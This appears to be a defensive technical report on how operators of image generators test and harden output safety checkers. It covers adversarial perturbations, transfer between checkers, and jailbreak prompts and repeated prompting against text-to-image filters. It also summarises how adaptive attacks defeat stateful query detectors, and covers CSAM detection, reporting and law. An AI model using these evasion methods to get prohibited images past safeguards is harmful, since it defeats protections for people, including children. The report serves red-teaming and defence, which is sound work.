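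Besides choosing a vision-language model, developers can use adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images, to make a CLIP encoder much harder to fool. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report that such an encoder detected sexual images with 75% accuracy under attack, compared with less than 40% for the alternatives. They also allowed changes of up to 8/255.

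### Transfer between checkers

An attacker without access to a checker can compute a perturbation on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Such transfer is a risk for any operator that keeps its checker secret but builds it from published parts.

**Example – two checkers with similar weights**

Suppose two linear checkers each have 150,528 weights, all with an absolute value of 0.001, and a perturbation computed for the first shifts its score by 1.5. If the two checkers' weights have the same sign for 90% of the inputs, the same perturbation shifts the second checker's score by 1.2. The shift falls to 0.3 if the signs agree for 60% of the inputs, and to zero if they agree for half.

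Tests on detectors of AI-generated images show a similar pattern. *RAID* (2025) tested perturbations computed on each of seven detectors against the other six. Those computed on one CLIP-based detector fooled the other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time. Those computed on two detectors with other designs fooled the rest at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time. *RAID* allowed changes at least six times as large as UnsafeBench did, so fainter perturbations would probably succeed less often.

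Attacks may transfer between detectors even when their training data or methods differ. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied detectors that try to reconstruct an image with a diffusion model, and found that they remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew neither the target's training data nor its detection method.

These detectors have a different task from safety checkers, but many safety checkers also share an encoder. Q16, MultiHeaded, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker all use CLIP. UnsafeBench does not show how often perturbations transfer among them, because Qu and colleagues attacked each classifier using its own gradients. RAID gives good reason to suspect that the transfer rate is high.

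Park and colleagues provide some evidence on safety checkers, although for prompts instead of pixels. They optimised prompts against the Stable Diffusion checker, then tried them on two others. The table shows the share of Stable Diffusion images that passed. The last row gives the results for I2P, a set of human-written prompts that were not optimised against a checker.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion checker | MultiHeaded | Q16 |
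|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 67.3% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.3% | 19.5% | 82.2% |
| I2P | 48.7% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

Images from the MMA-Diffusion prompts got past Q16 more often than they got past the attack's original target, probably because Q16 had hardly any nudity in its training data and not because the attack transferred. Q16 also passed about as many images from the I2P prompts. An auditor who measures transfer therefore needs the second checker's baseline miss rate on comparable images.

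### Research models and commercial services

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) slightly altered reference images so that generators produced prohibited pictures that got past three differently built checkers. The attack worked without access to the checkers' internals, but its success rate varied widely between checkers. This threat is more realistic than UnsafeBench's because the attacker only needs to control an uploaded image.

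However, the experiments used openly published generators and checkers. The researchers say they did not attack any deployed commercial service, and they call finding a suitable stand-in for a fully proprietary model "non-trivial". Their success rates are therefore not estimates for a service such as ChatGPT, which has its own models and also checks the request and any uploaded images.

The research setting is close to that of a small business that runs Stable Diffusion with a published checker. The result is therefore direct evidence of a weakness in such a business's system, particularly if it lets users upload reference images.

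Operators of large services have less reason for alarm, but the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that their services are safe. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues made Google's labelling service mislabel images without access to its parameters. An attacker has less control with an image generator than with that service, and the generator's operator can limit repeated attempts, but we can't tell from either fact how often an attack would succeed.

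An operator can decide which tests it needs from the inputs it accepts:

- **Prompts only.** Users cannot place a chosen perturbation in the finished pixels, so testing with prompts should come first. A white-box test is still useful for comparing two checkers before choosing one.
- **Prompts and reference images.** The operator should test altered uploads through the whole service, including any resizing or compression, and ask people to label the pictures that come out.
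- **Uploads that go straight to a checker.** Attackers control the finished pixels here, so the operator should run white-box tests on its own checker and transfer tests from published models that use the same encoder.

Each reported result should include the limit on the change, the attacks used and what the attacker knew. Calling a checker "robust" means little without these details, since the same copy of NudeNet scored 1.000 under random noise and 0.003 under PGD.

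## Repeated prompting against a checker that only says yes or no

A user who can only type prompts cannot adjust individual pixels but can submit more prompts. Each new wording or random seed produces a different image, which the checker judges separately. The user can keep the images that pass without knowing how the checker works.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If a checker misses a fraction m of prohibited images and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n prohibited images passes is 1 − (1 − m)^n.

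| Miss rate | 1 image | 3 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% | 92% |

If a checker misses 5% of prohibited images, at least one passes in 64% of runs of 20 such images and 92% of runs of 50. The average miss rate predicts how many prohibited images a service will deliver in total, but it greatly understates how many determined users will get one. Keeping the chance of any miss across 50 images to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.1%, which only a very large test could demonstrate.

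Only prohibited images count towards n. If half of a user's requests produce harmless images, the user needs about 40 requests to generate 20 prohibited images.

Suspending the account at the third block lowers the user's chance of success to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14% for one account, because at least one of the first three prohibited images must pass the checker.

### When attempts are not independent

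A checker's decisions on images from the same prompt are rarely independent, so the same average miss rate can lead to very different results.

**Example – one average, three patterns**

A user runs one prompt 20 times with different seeds, and every run produces a prohibited image. The checker's average miss rate across all prompts is 5%.

| How the misses are spread | Chance that at least one image passes |
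|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 5% miss rate | 64% |
| Half the prompts have a 10% miss rate, the rest 0% | 44% |
| The checker always misses 5% of prompts and never misses the rest | 5% |

In the last case, changing the seed does not help. But a user who tries 20 unrelated prompts again has a 64% chance of getting an image past the checker, and can reuse or share any prompt that works.

People also learn from refusals. If they reword their requests to resemble ones that passed, their chances of getting past the checker rise with each attempt, and the formula underestimates the risk. An operator can compare the miss rates of different test prompts to see how far attempts on its own service are from being independent.

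### Image checkers and adversarial prompts

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested image checkers alone and then as part of a complete service under attack. For the first test, they generated images with ten models and had people label them, which left 5,439 prohibited images and 6,000 harmless ones.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
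| MultiHeaded, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Even GPT-4o missed 13.6% of the prohibited images. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one image through.

OpenAI's 4.0% is partly due to a gap in coverage, because the benchmark also prohibited disinformation, harassment and other content that the service does not check images for. Coverage probably doesn't explain all of it, because the service's AUC-ROC was 0.50, no better than chance, although Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured more than 0.9 for sexual content, violence and self-harm. An operator should repeat this measurement before relying on it.

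The second test started from 400 harmful prompts, 50 in each of eight categories. Jin and colleagues applied five published attack methods to them, three black-box and two white-box. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and MultiHeaded checked the images. GPT-4o classified the delivered images as prohibited or not, and human annotators then reviewed its classifications. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 as shares of all adversarial prompts.

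| Attack | Passed both checks | Also judged prohibited | Also confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% |

Results on the six other generators in the comparison were similar, and no attack had a success rate above 8.25% on any of them.

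Only 33 of the 228 DACA prompts that passed both checks produced an image that GPT-4o judged prohibited. The other 195 mostly produced harmless pictures, which the image checker was right to pass. The first column counts all 228, so DACA's figure there, eight times SneakyPrompt's, overstates its effectiveness.

For the last three attacks, the first two columns are identical on all seven generators. It would be surprising if every delivered image had been prohibited, so the match may come from how the researchers counted attempts.

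Even a success rate of 8.25% per prompt would give an attacker an 82% chance of at least one success in 20 independent prompts.

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47% for prompts that took little effort to write.

### Three events in one success rate

An attack on a complete service succeeds only if three things happen: the prompt passes the prompt filter, the generator produces a prohibited image, and the output checker passes that image. The success rate is therefore a product:

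success rate = P(prompt passes) × P(image is prohibited, if the prompt passed) × P(checker passes it, if it is prohibited)

*JailbreakDiffBench* multiplies three yes-or-no results for each prompt and averages the products. Only the last of the three gives the output checker's miss rate, and readers cannot tell from the final figure which layer stopped the failed attacks.

**Example – the same success rate from two services**

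| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the prompt filter | 800 | 100 |
| Produced a prohibited image | 400 | 80 |
| Passed the output checker | 80 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 8% | 8% |
| Output checker's miss rate | 20% | 100% |

Service B's output checker does nothing. If its operator loosened the prompt filter to please customers, the success rate could rise several times over.

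The benchmark's own service may have been closer to B than to A. Its image checker, MultiHeaded, missed 46.5% of the prohibited images in the first test, while its prompt filter, GPT-4o-mini, caught 98.5% of a set of MMA-Diffusion prompts. The prompt filter therefore probably accounts for most of MMA-Diffusion's low success rate.

How success is defined also affects the middle factor. Jin and colleagues first define a successful attack as one whose image matches the original request, but their formula for the success rate omits this condition, so a harmful picture of something the user never asked for counts as a success. The human-verified rate includes only images that GPT-4o had already judged harmful, so human review could only lower the count. Prohibited images that GPT-4o missed appear in neither rate.

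Mislabelled starting prompts can also distort the results. When the annotators relabelled the supposedly harmful prompts in I2P, they classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant to image safety. A study that treated every image generated from an I2P prompt as prohibited would count many of the checker's correct decisions as misses.

Some studies generate several images from each prompt and count a success if any of them gets through. A success rate of 70% with four independent images per prompt corresponds to about 26% per image. An audit report should therefore give the number of images per prompt and the count at each of the three stages.

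### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Limits designed to protect a company's servers are far too high to stop repeated prompting. If a checker misses 5% of prohibited images, a user needs to generate 20 of them on average to get one through. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) noted in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute.

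A low limit on all requests would frustrate ordinary customers, who often generate dozens of pictures to get one they like. An operator can instead limit blocked requests, for example by making the user wait after each block and suspending the account at the third. Blocks by the prompt filter should also count, since they use up some of the user's chances before the model generates an image.

Suspending accounts is less effective when attackers can easily open new ones. If the checker misses 5% of attempts and each account is suspended after three blocks, the chance of at least one success rises from 14% with one account to 37% with three and 66% with seven. Chen and colleagues assume that each account takes some money or effort to open, such as a fee or a valid phone number or payment card. An operator can make this harder by refusing new accounts that use the same card or number as a suspended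 one.

Other account-level signals include the share of requests that are blocked and a series of small rewordings after a refusal. The share is more informative than the number of blocks, because a customer who makes many requests will eventually have several blocked by mistake.

### What a refusal gives away

If a refusal includes a score, the user can see whether the last change helped. Ilyas and colleagues needed far more queries without the scores. An image generator should therefore withhold both the score and the name of the layer that blocked the request. Response time can also reveal the layer, because a prompt filter refuses a request before the service has made an image.

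Someone who keeps prompting only needs to know whether each image passed, and a yes-or-no checker still reveals that. Refusals that give no reason therefore hinder a systematic search much more than they hinder repeated attempts.

A suspension also reveals which behaviour the operator has noticed, so Chen and colleagues suggest delaying it. In one version, the operator suspends accounts only at fixed points in their query history, each 10% further along than the last. An attacker then gains at most 10% more queries, which matters little when an attack takes thousands. But on an image generator, suspending a user after the sixth block rather than the third would raise the user's chance of success from 14% to 26%. An operator could instead stop delivering images immediately and announce the suspension later.

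### Recognising related requests

A stateful defence records queries and looks for patterns across them. Researchers developed these defences against black-box attacks that submit many slightly different copies of one image to a classifier.

Chen and colleagues' system works as follows:

1. A neural network converts each submitted image into 256 numbers, trained so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
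2. The system measures the average distance between the new image and the 50 most similar images from the same account.
3. If that distance is below a threshold, the system reports an attack and the operator can close the account.

The detection threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. In tests on very small images, one standard attack triggered an average of 288 detections per success, and another triggered 6,377. The best attack that the defence's designers built against it still triggered 97, so an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts.

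*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts does not help an attacker. The system reduces each image to a fingerprint of one-way hashes, short codes that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Small changes to an image leave most of its fingerprint intact. The system detected most attacks within two to six queries, and rejecting each detected query reduced their success rate to 0%.

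*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) later showed that attackers who adapted to these defences could raise their success rate against four of them, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%. Against Chen and colleagues' system, they needed as few as two accounts.

Later defences use more than the similarity of individual queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines the history of related queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds patterns in how the classifier's answers change over time. Both respond sensibly to the 2023 attacks, but the earlier defences also looked secure until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

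Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop someone who will accept any misclassified image. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so such a person would need only about 13 random tries. Most people who repeatedly prompt an image generator are in this position, since they want a certain kind of picture and have no particular file to disguise.

Two images from different seeds can also differ in nearly every pixel, so a fingerprint like Blacklight's would probably not match them. An operator would have to compare meaning instead, for example with embeddings of the prompts or of the blocked images. None of these studies tested this approach on a hosted generator.

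Similarity between prompts is weak evidence of evasion by itself, because honest users also send long series of similar prompts while they refine a picture. Similarity to a request that the service has just blocked is stronger evidence. An operator could respond by sending the next few images from that account to a stricter check, which inconveniences an honest user much less than a suspension.

### Costs to honest users

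*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically how a stateful defence's detection rate depends on the false positives it allows. Feng and colleagues measured the trade-off on about a million ordinary images. Making Blacklight's threshold stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 mistaken rejections instead of 2,000 on a million requests a day. The adapted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

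A suspension rule also accumulates the output checker's mistakes.

**Example – three mistaken blocks**

If a service wrongly blocks 1% of permitted images and suspends accounts at the third block without ever resetting the count, a customer who generates 20 permitted images a day has a 58% chance of suspension within 15 days.

If the count resets every day, the chance falls to about 0.1% a day. Over a year of daily use, that still adds up to about 31%.

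These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Someone who illustrates medical textbooks or paints nudes will accumulate wrongful blocks much faster than the average customer. A person should therefore review the blocked images before a suspension becomes permanent, and customers should be able to appeal. Appeals also make uninformative refusals less of a problem, because a reviewer can explain a mistake without revealing the checker's scores.

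### Costs to privacy

Every stateful defence must store users' past requests. Chen and colleagues point out that storing whole images creates a privacy risk, so their system keeps only the 256 numbers for each image. Prompts can be at least as sensitive as images, and an embedding of a prompt still carries much of its meaning.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that filters that pool records across accounts can also reveal what other people submitted. If a service rejects a query because it resembles an earlier one, a person who has never sent anything similar can infer that somebody else did. Keeping separate records for each account avoids this leak but does little against a user with many accounts. An operator could use matches between accounts only to alert its own reviewers, leaving the answer the user sees unchanged.

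Deleting records early protects privacy but helps patient attackers.

**Example – a record that lasts 100 hours**

If a service suspends an account at the third block within a 100-hour period and deletes the record after each period, a user who stops after two blocks per period can accumulate 20 blocked attempts in about six weeks without being suspended.

A reasonable compromise is to delete records of ordinary requests quickly and keep records of confirmed violations longer. The violation records need only the account, date and category, not the prompt or image.

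### Testing a service with repeated attempts

An auditor can measure these effects with the same harmless stand-in as in the tests of size and layout, by temporarily treating dogs as a banned category:

1. Set up a test copy of the service with its usual limits and suspension rules, and choose thresholds that give the stand-in category a realistic miss rate.
2. Ask testers to obtain a picture of a dog, giving them only the information that a customer would have.
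3. Record every prompt, seed, image and decision, including which layer made each block.
4. Have people label the images, including those that the service blocked.
5. Report the share of testers who succeeded within 1, 5, 20 and 50 attempts, first with the account measures switched off and then with them on.
6. Run ordinary customers' requests through the same rules, with the customers' permission, and report how many accounts the service would wrongly suspend.

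The auditor can use the results to compare account rules but should not use them to estimate the miss rate for a real category. The number of testers matters more than the number of images. If none of 30 testers succeeds within 50 attempts, the true share of similar users who would succeed could still be about 10%.

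## Detecting synthetic child sexual abuse imagery

Most of the tests described so far start with a set of prohibited images. Auditors and operators cannot lawfully collect or generate such a set for child sexual abuse imagery in most countries, because making or possessing it is a crime, even to test a safeguard.

Two non-profits do much of the work of identifying this material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. The UK-based Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assesses suspected abuse imagery and works to have it removed from the internet.

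### Matching known images

Hash matching recognises images that somebody has already identified:

1. An analyst confirms that an image shows abuse.
2. A program computes the image's hash, a short code that identifies the image without showing it.
3. The analyst's organisation adds the hash to a list and shares the list with companies.
4. Each company computes the hashes of the images it handles and looks for matches.

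A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so it can also identify inexact copies, such as thumbnails.

NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which use them voluntarily. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its own list that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

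Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Hash matching identifies the repeats automatically, so analysts view fewer of them and can concentrate on new images, which may show a child who is still in danger.

A newly generated image has no entry on any list, so it will almost never match.

**Example – a new image and 12.1 million hashes**

If each hash were a random string of 64 bits, there would be about 1.8 × 10^19 possible strings, and the chance of a new image exactly matching one of 12.1 million entries would be less than one in a trillion. Real hashes are not random, and perceptual matching allows small differences, but a new image must still look very similar to a listed one to match.

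Hash matching is therefore a poor output checker for new images. Operators of image generators should still run it on images that users upload, and developers should run it on training data. Once analysts confirm that a generated image is illegal, hash matching also lets other companies block copies. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF puts photorealistic generated images on its main hash list, and cartoons and other non-photographic images on a separate one. An operator that subscribes to only one list should know which it has.

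People can also use NCMEC's Take It Down service, which creates hashes of sexual or nude images taken of them before they turned 18 and gives the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025, the service received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

### What classifiers add

A classifier analyses an image's content rather than matching it against known images, so it can flag new ones. Some classifiers are trained specifically on abuse imagery, which requires lawful access to that material. An operator can also combine a general sexual-content detector with an age estimator and block any sexual image in which someone might be a child.

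OpenAI's moderation service does not replace the second tool, because its category for minors covers only text.

On a service that prohibits all sexual images, the sexual-content detector should block the image whatever the person's age. If the age estimate indicates that the person may be a child, a trained reviewer then has to look at the image, and the operator may have to report it.

Reviewers are necessary because most of the flagged images will be false alarms if abuse imagery is rare.

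**Example – ten images in a million**

If a service generates a million images a day and ten of them are abuse imagery, a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag nine of the ten and about 1,000 other images. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be abuse imagery.

The service can block all of them at once, since wrongly blocking a picture does little harm. Reporting 1,000 innocent customers to the police every day would do much more harm, and would also delay work on real cases.

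### From a flagged image to the police

US law requires companies to report suspected abuse imagery to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. Operators elsewhere need to find out what their own law requires before the first case arises. A sensible procedure would be as follows:

1. The service blocks the image and stops generating for that account.
2. A trained reviewer looks at no more than is needed to decide whether to report it. Lawyers should approve this procedure in advance.
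3. The operator sends the report, with the account details, the time, the likely location, any uploaded file and a note that the image is AI-generated.
4. The operator preserves or deletes the image as the law requires. Nobody copies it into a test set, a bug report or training data.

NCMEC staff label reported files with the type of content and the child's estimated age range, which helps police decide what to investigate first. NCMEC then makes the reports available to US agencies or to partners in other countries. In 2025, 77% of the reports concerned uploads from outside the US. NCMEC also escalated more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

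A report with little information may be useless to the police. Reports that NCMEC calls "referrals" usually include user details, imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it has too little information or concerns an image that many people have already reported. More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 lacked the information to show where the offence took place. This was true of more than half the reports from 12 companies that NCMEC named, including Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC has since seen significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI.

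Companies also rarely mark files as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The operator of an image generator knows which images its own model made, so it has no good reason to leave them unmarked.

### What the published figures count

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than 75%, so a change in one company's detection or reporting can change the total considerably. NCMEC lists the outcomes as 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to 23.3 million, more than the number of reports received, perhaps because NCMEC counts a report again when it goes to more than one agency.

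The number of reports connected with generative AI depends even more on the counting rule. In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gave the same total in May, but by August NCMEC had changed it to "more than 400,000". The table compares the two counts.

| Type of report | March and May 2026 | August 2026 |
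|---|---|---|
| Amazon reports with no actionable information | 1.1 million | Left out |
| Other reports of abuse imagery in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse imagery | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Attempts to generate it | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| AI tools used on existing abuse files | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
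| Use of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total given | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

NCMEC counted 67,000 such reports in 2024, so the increase was about 22-fold under the earlier rule and about sixfold under the later one. The Amazon reports concerned possible abuse imagery found in training data, so they are weak evidence of how people use image generators. The best measure of that use is probably the 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse imagery, including altered versions of existing abuse files.

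The IWF's totals are much smaller because it counts material its analysts have assessed. In 2025 it assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 contained abuse imagery or led to it. One report may contain a web address, an image, a video or a way of finding such material, so reports and images are different units. This explains why the IWF has published three figures for realistic AI-generated imagery in the same year:

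- **491 reports**, up from 193 in 2024, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).
- **4,586 still images**, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded. Another 81 AI-generated images fell under the separate UK law on non-photographic imagery.
- **8,029 images and videos**, up 14% on 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This adds 3,443 videos, a figure given by Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, to the still images.

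The newest figure is for the first half of 2026, when the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The IWF has confirmed that this count exceeded the total for all of 2025. Because it covers only still images, it should be compared with the 4,586 for 2025, not the 8,029, which makes it 38% higher than the previous full year's count.

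Children are also reporting more sexual images that they believe are fake. Report Remove, a UK service for young people, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These images may have been altered with ordinary editing software, so the figure is not a count of AI-generated imagery.

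These numbers all measure what people found and reported, so a rise may mean that there is more abuse imagery or that companies are looking harder. The second effect can be large. For example, online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes directly to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory.

### Estimating age

Developers train age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The usual measure of its error is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimated and true ages. In 2024, NIST published an evaluation of six programs that reported a mean absolute error of 3.1 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 evaluation. Accuracy varied with image quality, sex, age and region of birth, and errors were usually larger for women.

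Because the legal boundary is 18, an error of about three years can lead the program to treat a child as an adult. A safety margin reduces this risk by requiring a person to look well over 18 before the program treats them as an adult.

**Example – a threshold of 25**

Suppose the estimates are correct on average and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years. The table shows how often the program would judge people of different ages to be at or above three thresholds.

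| True age | Judged 18 or over | Judged 21 or over | Judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 reduces the share of 17-year-olds the program treats as adults from 37% to 0.4%, because 18 is only a third of a standard deviation above their true age, while 25 is 2.7 standard deviations above it.

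The drawback is that the program treats 84% of 22-year-olds as possible children. That would be a serious problem for a website that used the estimate to decide whether real people could enter. It matters much less for an image generator, because nobody is denied entry. A service that permits adult content would only refuse sexual pictures of people who look young, and a service that prohibits sexual content would lose only some reviewers' time.

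However, the 0.4% depends on the assumptions. If errors are normally distributed, a mean absolute error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, and the share of 17-year-olds judged 25 or over rises to about 2%. With a standard deviation of three years, the share is also about 2% in a group whose ages the program overestimates by two years on average. Real errors may also include more very large mistakes than a normal distribution predicts.

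Operators should therefore measure this share on ordinary photographs of 17-year-olds and report it separately by sex and region. To show with 95% confidence that the share is at most 0.4% in a group, they need to test about 750 photographs from that group without an error. When a picture shows several people, the decision should depend on the youngest-looking one.

### Generated people have no true age

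A generated person has no actual age to check an estimate against, so the program can only estimate apparent age, or how old the person looks.

The law uses appearance for a similar reason. If it required proof that the person in the picture was under 18, a wholly generated image could never meet the definition. In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child. EU Directive 2011/93 covers people who appear to be children, and the US federal definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor. Services should likewise judge the picture, whatever age a user claims for the person in it.

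An operator can test a program that estimates apparent age on ordinary, non-sexual generated portraits, comparing its estimate for each face with those of several people. This measures agreement with human judgement, so the results are not directly comparable with NIST's figures for real people.

**Example – an average that hides disagreement**

Suppose six of ten people estimate that a generated face is 24 years old and the other four estimate 16. The average is 20.8, so a test that recorded only the average would count the face as an adult's, although four people saw a child. The operator should keep the individual estimates and treat such a face as a possible child's.

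Apparent age is also not always enough to identify an illegal image. A sexual image of a real 17-year-old who looks 30 is still illegal, but both a classifier and a reviewer may fail to recognise it from the picture alone. This is one reason to check uploads against hash lists as well.

### Why ordinary red-teaming is unlawful

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For most categories of prohibited images, a tester tries to obtain the images and counts the successes, but with child sexual abuse imagery each success could be a crime. Before the UK changed its law, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such imagery even when testing a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

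An operator without specific legal authority should therefore not attempt such a test, and should not ask an outside auditor to do it either. It can test the parts of its checker separately, using lawful material:

1. Measure the sexual-content detector's recall and false positive rate on lawful images of adults.
2. Measure the age estimator's error on ordinary photographs of clothed people of known age, who have agreed to this use. For children, a parent should also agree.
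3. Test the rule that combines the two results by entering made-up scores. A high sexual-content score with an estimated age of 24 should block the image and alert a reviewer.
4. Test hash matching and the route to a reviewer with a harmless picture whose hash is on a private test list.

These results put limits on how well the whole checker can perform.

**Example – combining two error rates**

A sexual-content detector misses 5% of sexual images, and an age estimator judges 0.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over. The checker alerts a reviewer only if both parts work, so it misses between 5% and 5.4% of sexual images of 17-year-olds. Widening the age margin further would reduce misses by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the operator should improve the sexual-content detector first.

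This calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same on illegal images, which the operator can't lawfully check. Component tests can therefore reveal a broken checker, but passing them doesn't prove that a checker works on those images. An operator that buys a specialised classifier should ask the supplier who tested it on real abuse imagery, under what legal authority, and with what recall and false positive rate.

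Authorised bodies can do the tests that operators cannot. Their results need careful reading, because a more thorough test usually finds more failures. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* notes that raw counts of harmful outputs may rise because a company has expanded its testing or improved its detection. A regulator that ranked companies by those counts would discourage them from looking for harmful outputs.

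Developers can also reduce the risk before training a model by removing abuse imagery from its training data. They can find known images by comparing the data with hash lists, and use classifiers to find others. They should record where each file they find came from, since a report without that information gives police little to act on. Removal does not prove that a model is safe, so the output checker is still needed. A business that uses somebody else's model can ask how the developer screened the training data, and choose another model if there is no clear answer.

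### The UK's authorised-testing law

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, covering tests for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Hanson, a Home Office minister, introduced it in the House of Lords on 27 November (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The government could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), among others.

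The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but the Act alone does not protect a developer who carries out testing. It lets ministers make regulations, and the defence protects only the people ministers authorise. Before testing, a developer needs to confirm that the regulations are in force and that its authorisation covers the planned test. The scheme is also voluntary. The IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results, and it wants safe design to be compulsory.

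The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence for AI models optimised to produce abuse imagery. The images were already illegal, but the models were not, according to the government's factsheet on the Act. In late August 2026, the Act's official text still marked this offence as "Prospective" for England and Wales, meaning it was not yet in force.

### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

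The EU has added two bans to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. From 2 December 2026, they will apply to systems that generate or manipulate:

- child sexual abuse material; or
- realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

The Council, which represents the member states, first added the bans in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include them. Changes to an existing intimate image count as manipulation only if they expose more of the body or alter the nature of the sexual activity.

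The rules differ for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The ban applies to a provider if such images are the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers also may not put these systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the changes. Deployers may not use a system to make the banned material.

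A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it for abuse. An output checker is an obvious safeguard, and records of its tests would help a provider show that it took the risk seriously, but a regulator could still find the safeguards inadequate. The consent rule is also strict. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A picture does not show consent, so most general services would find it simpler to block all realistic intimate images of identifiable people.

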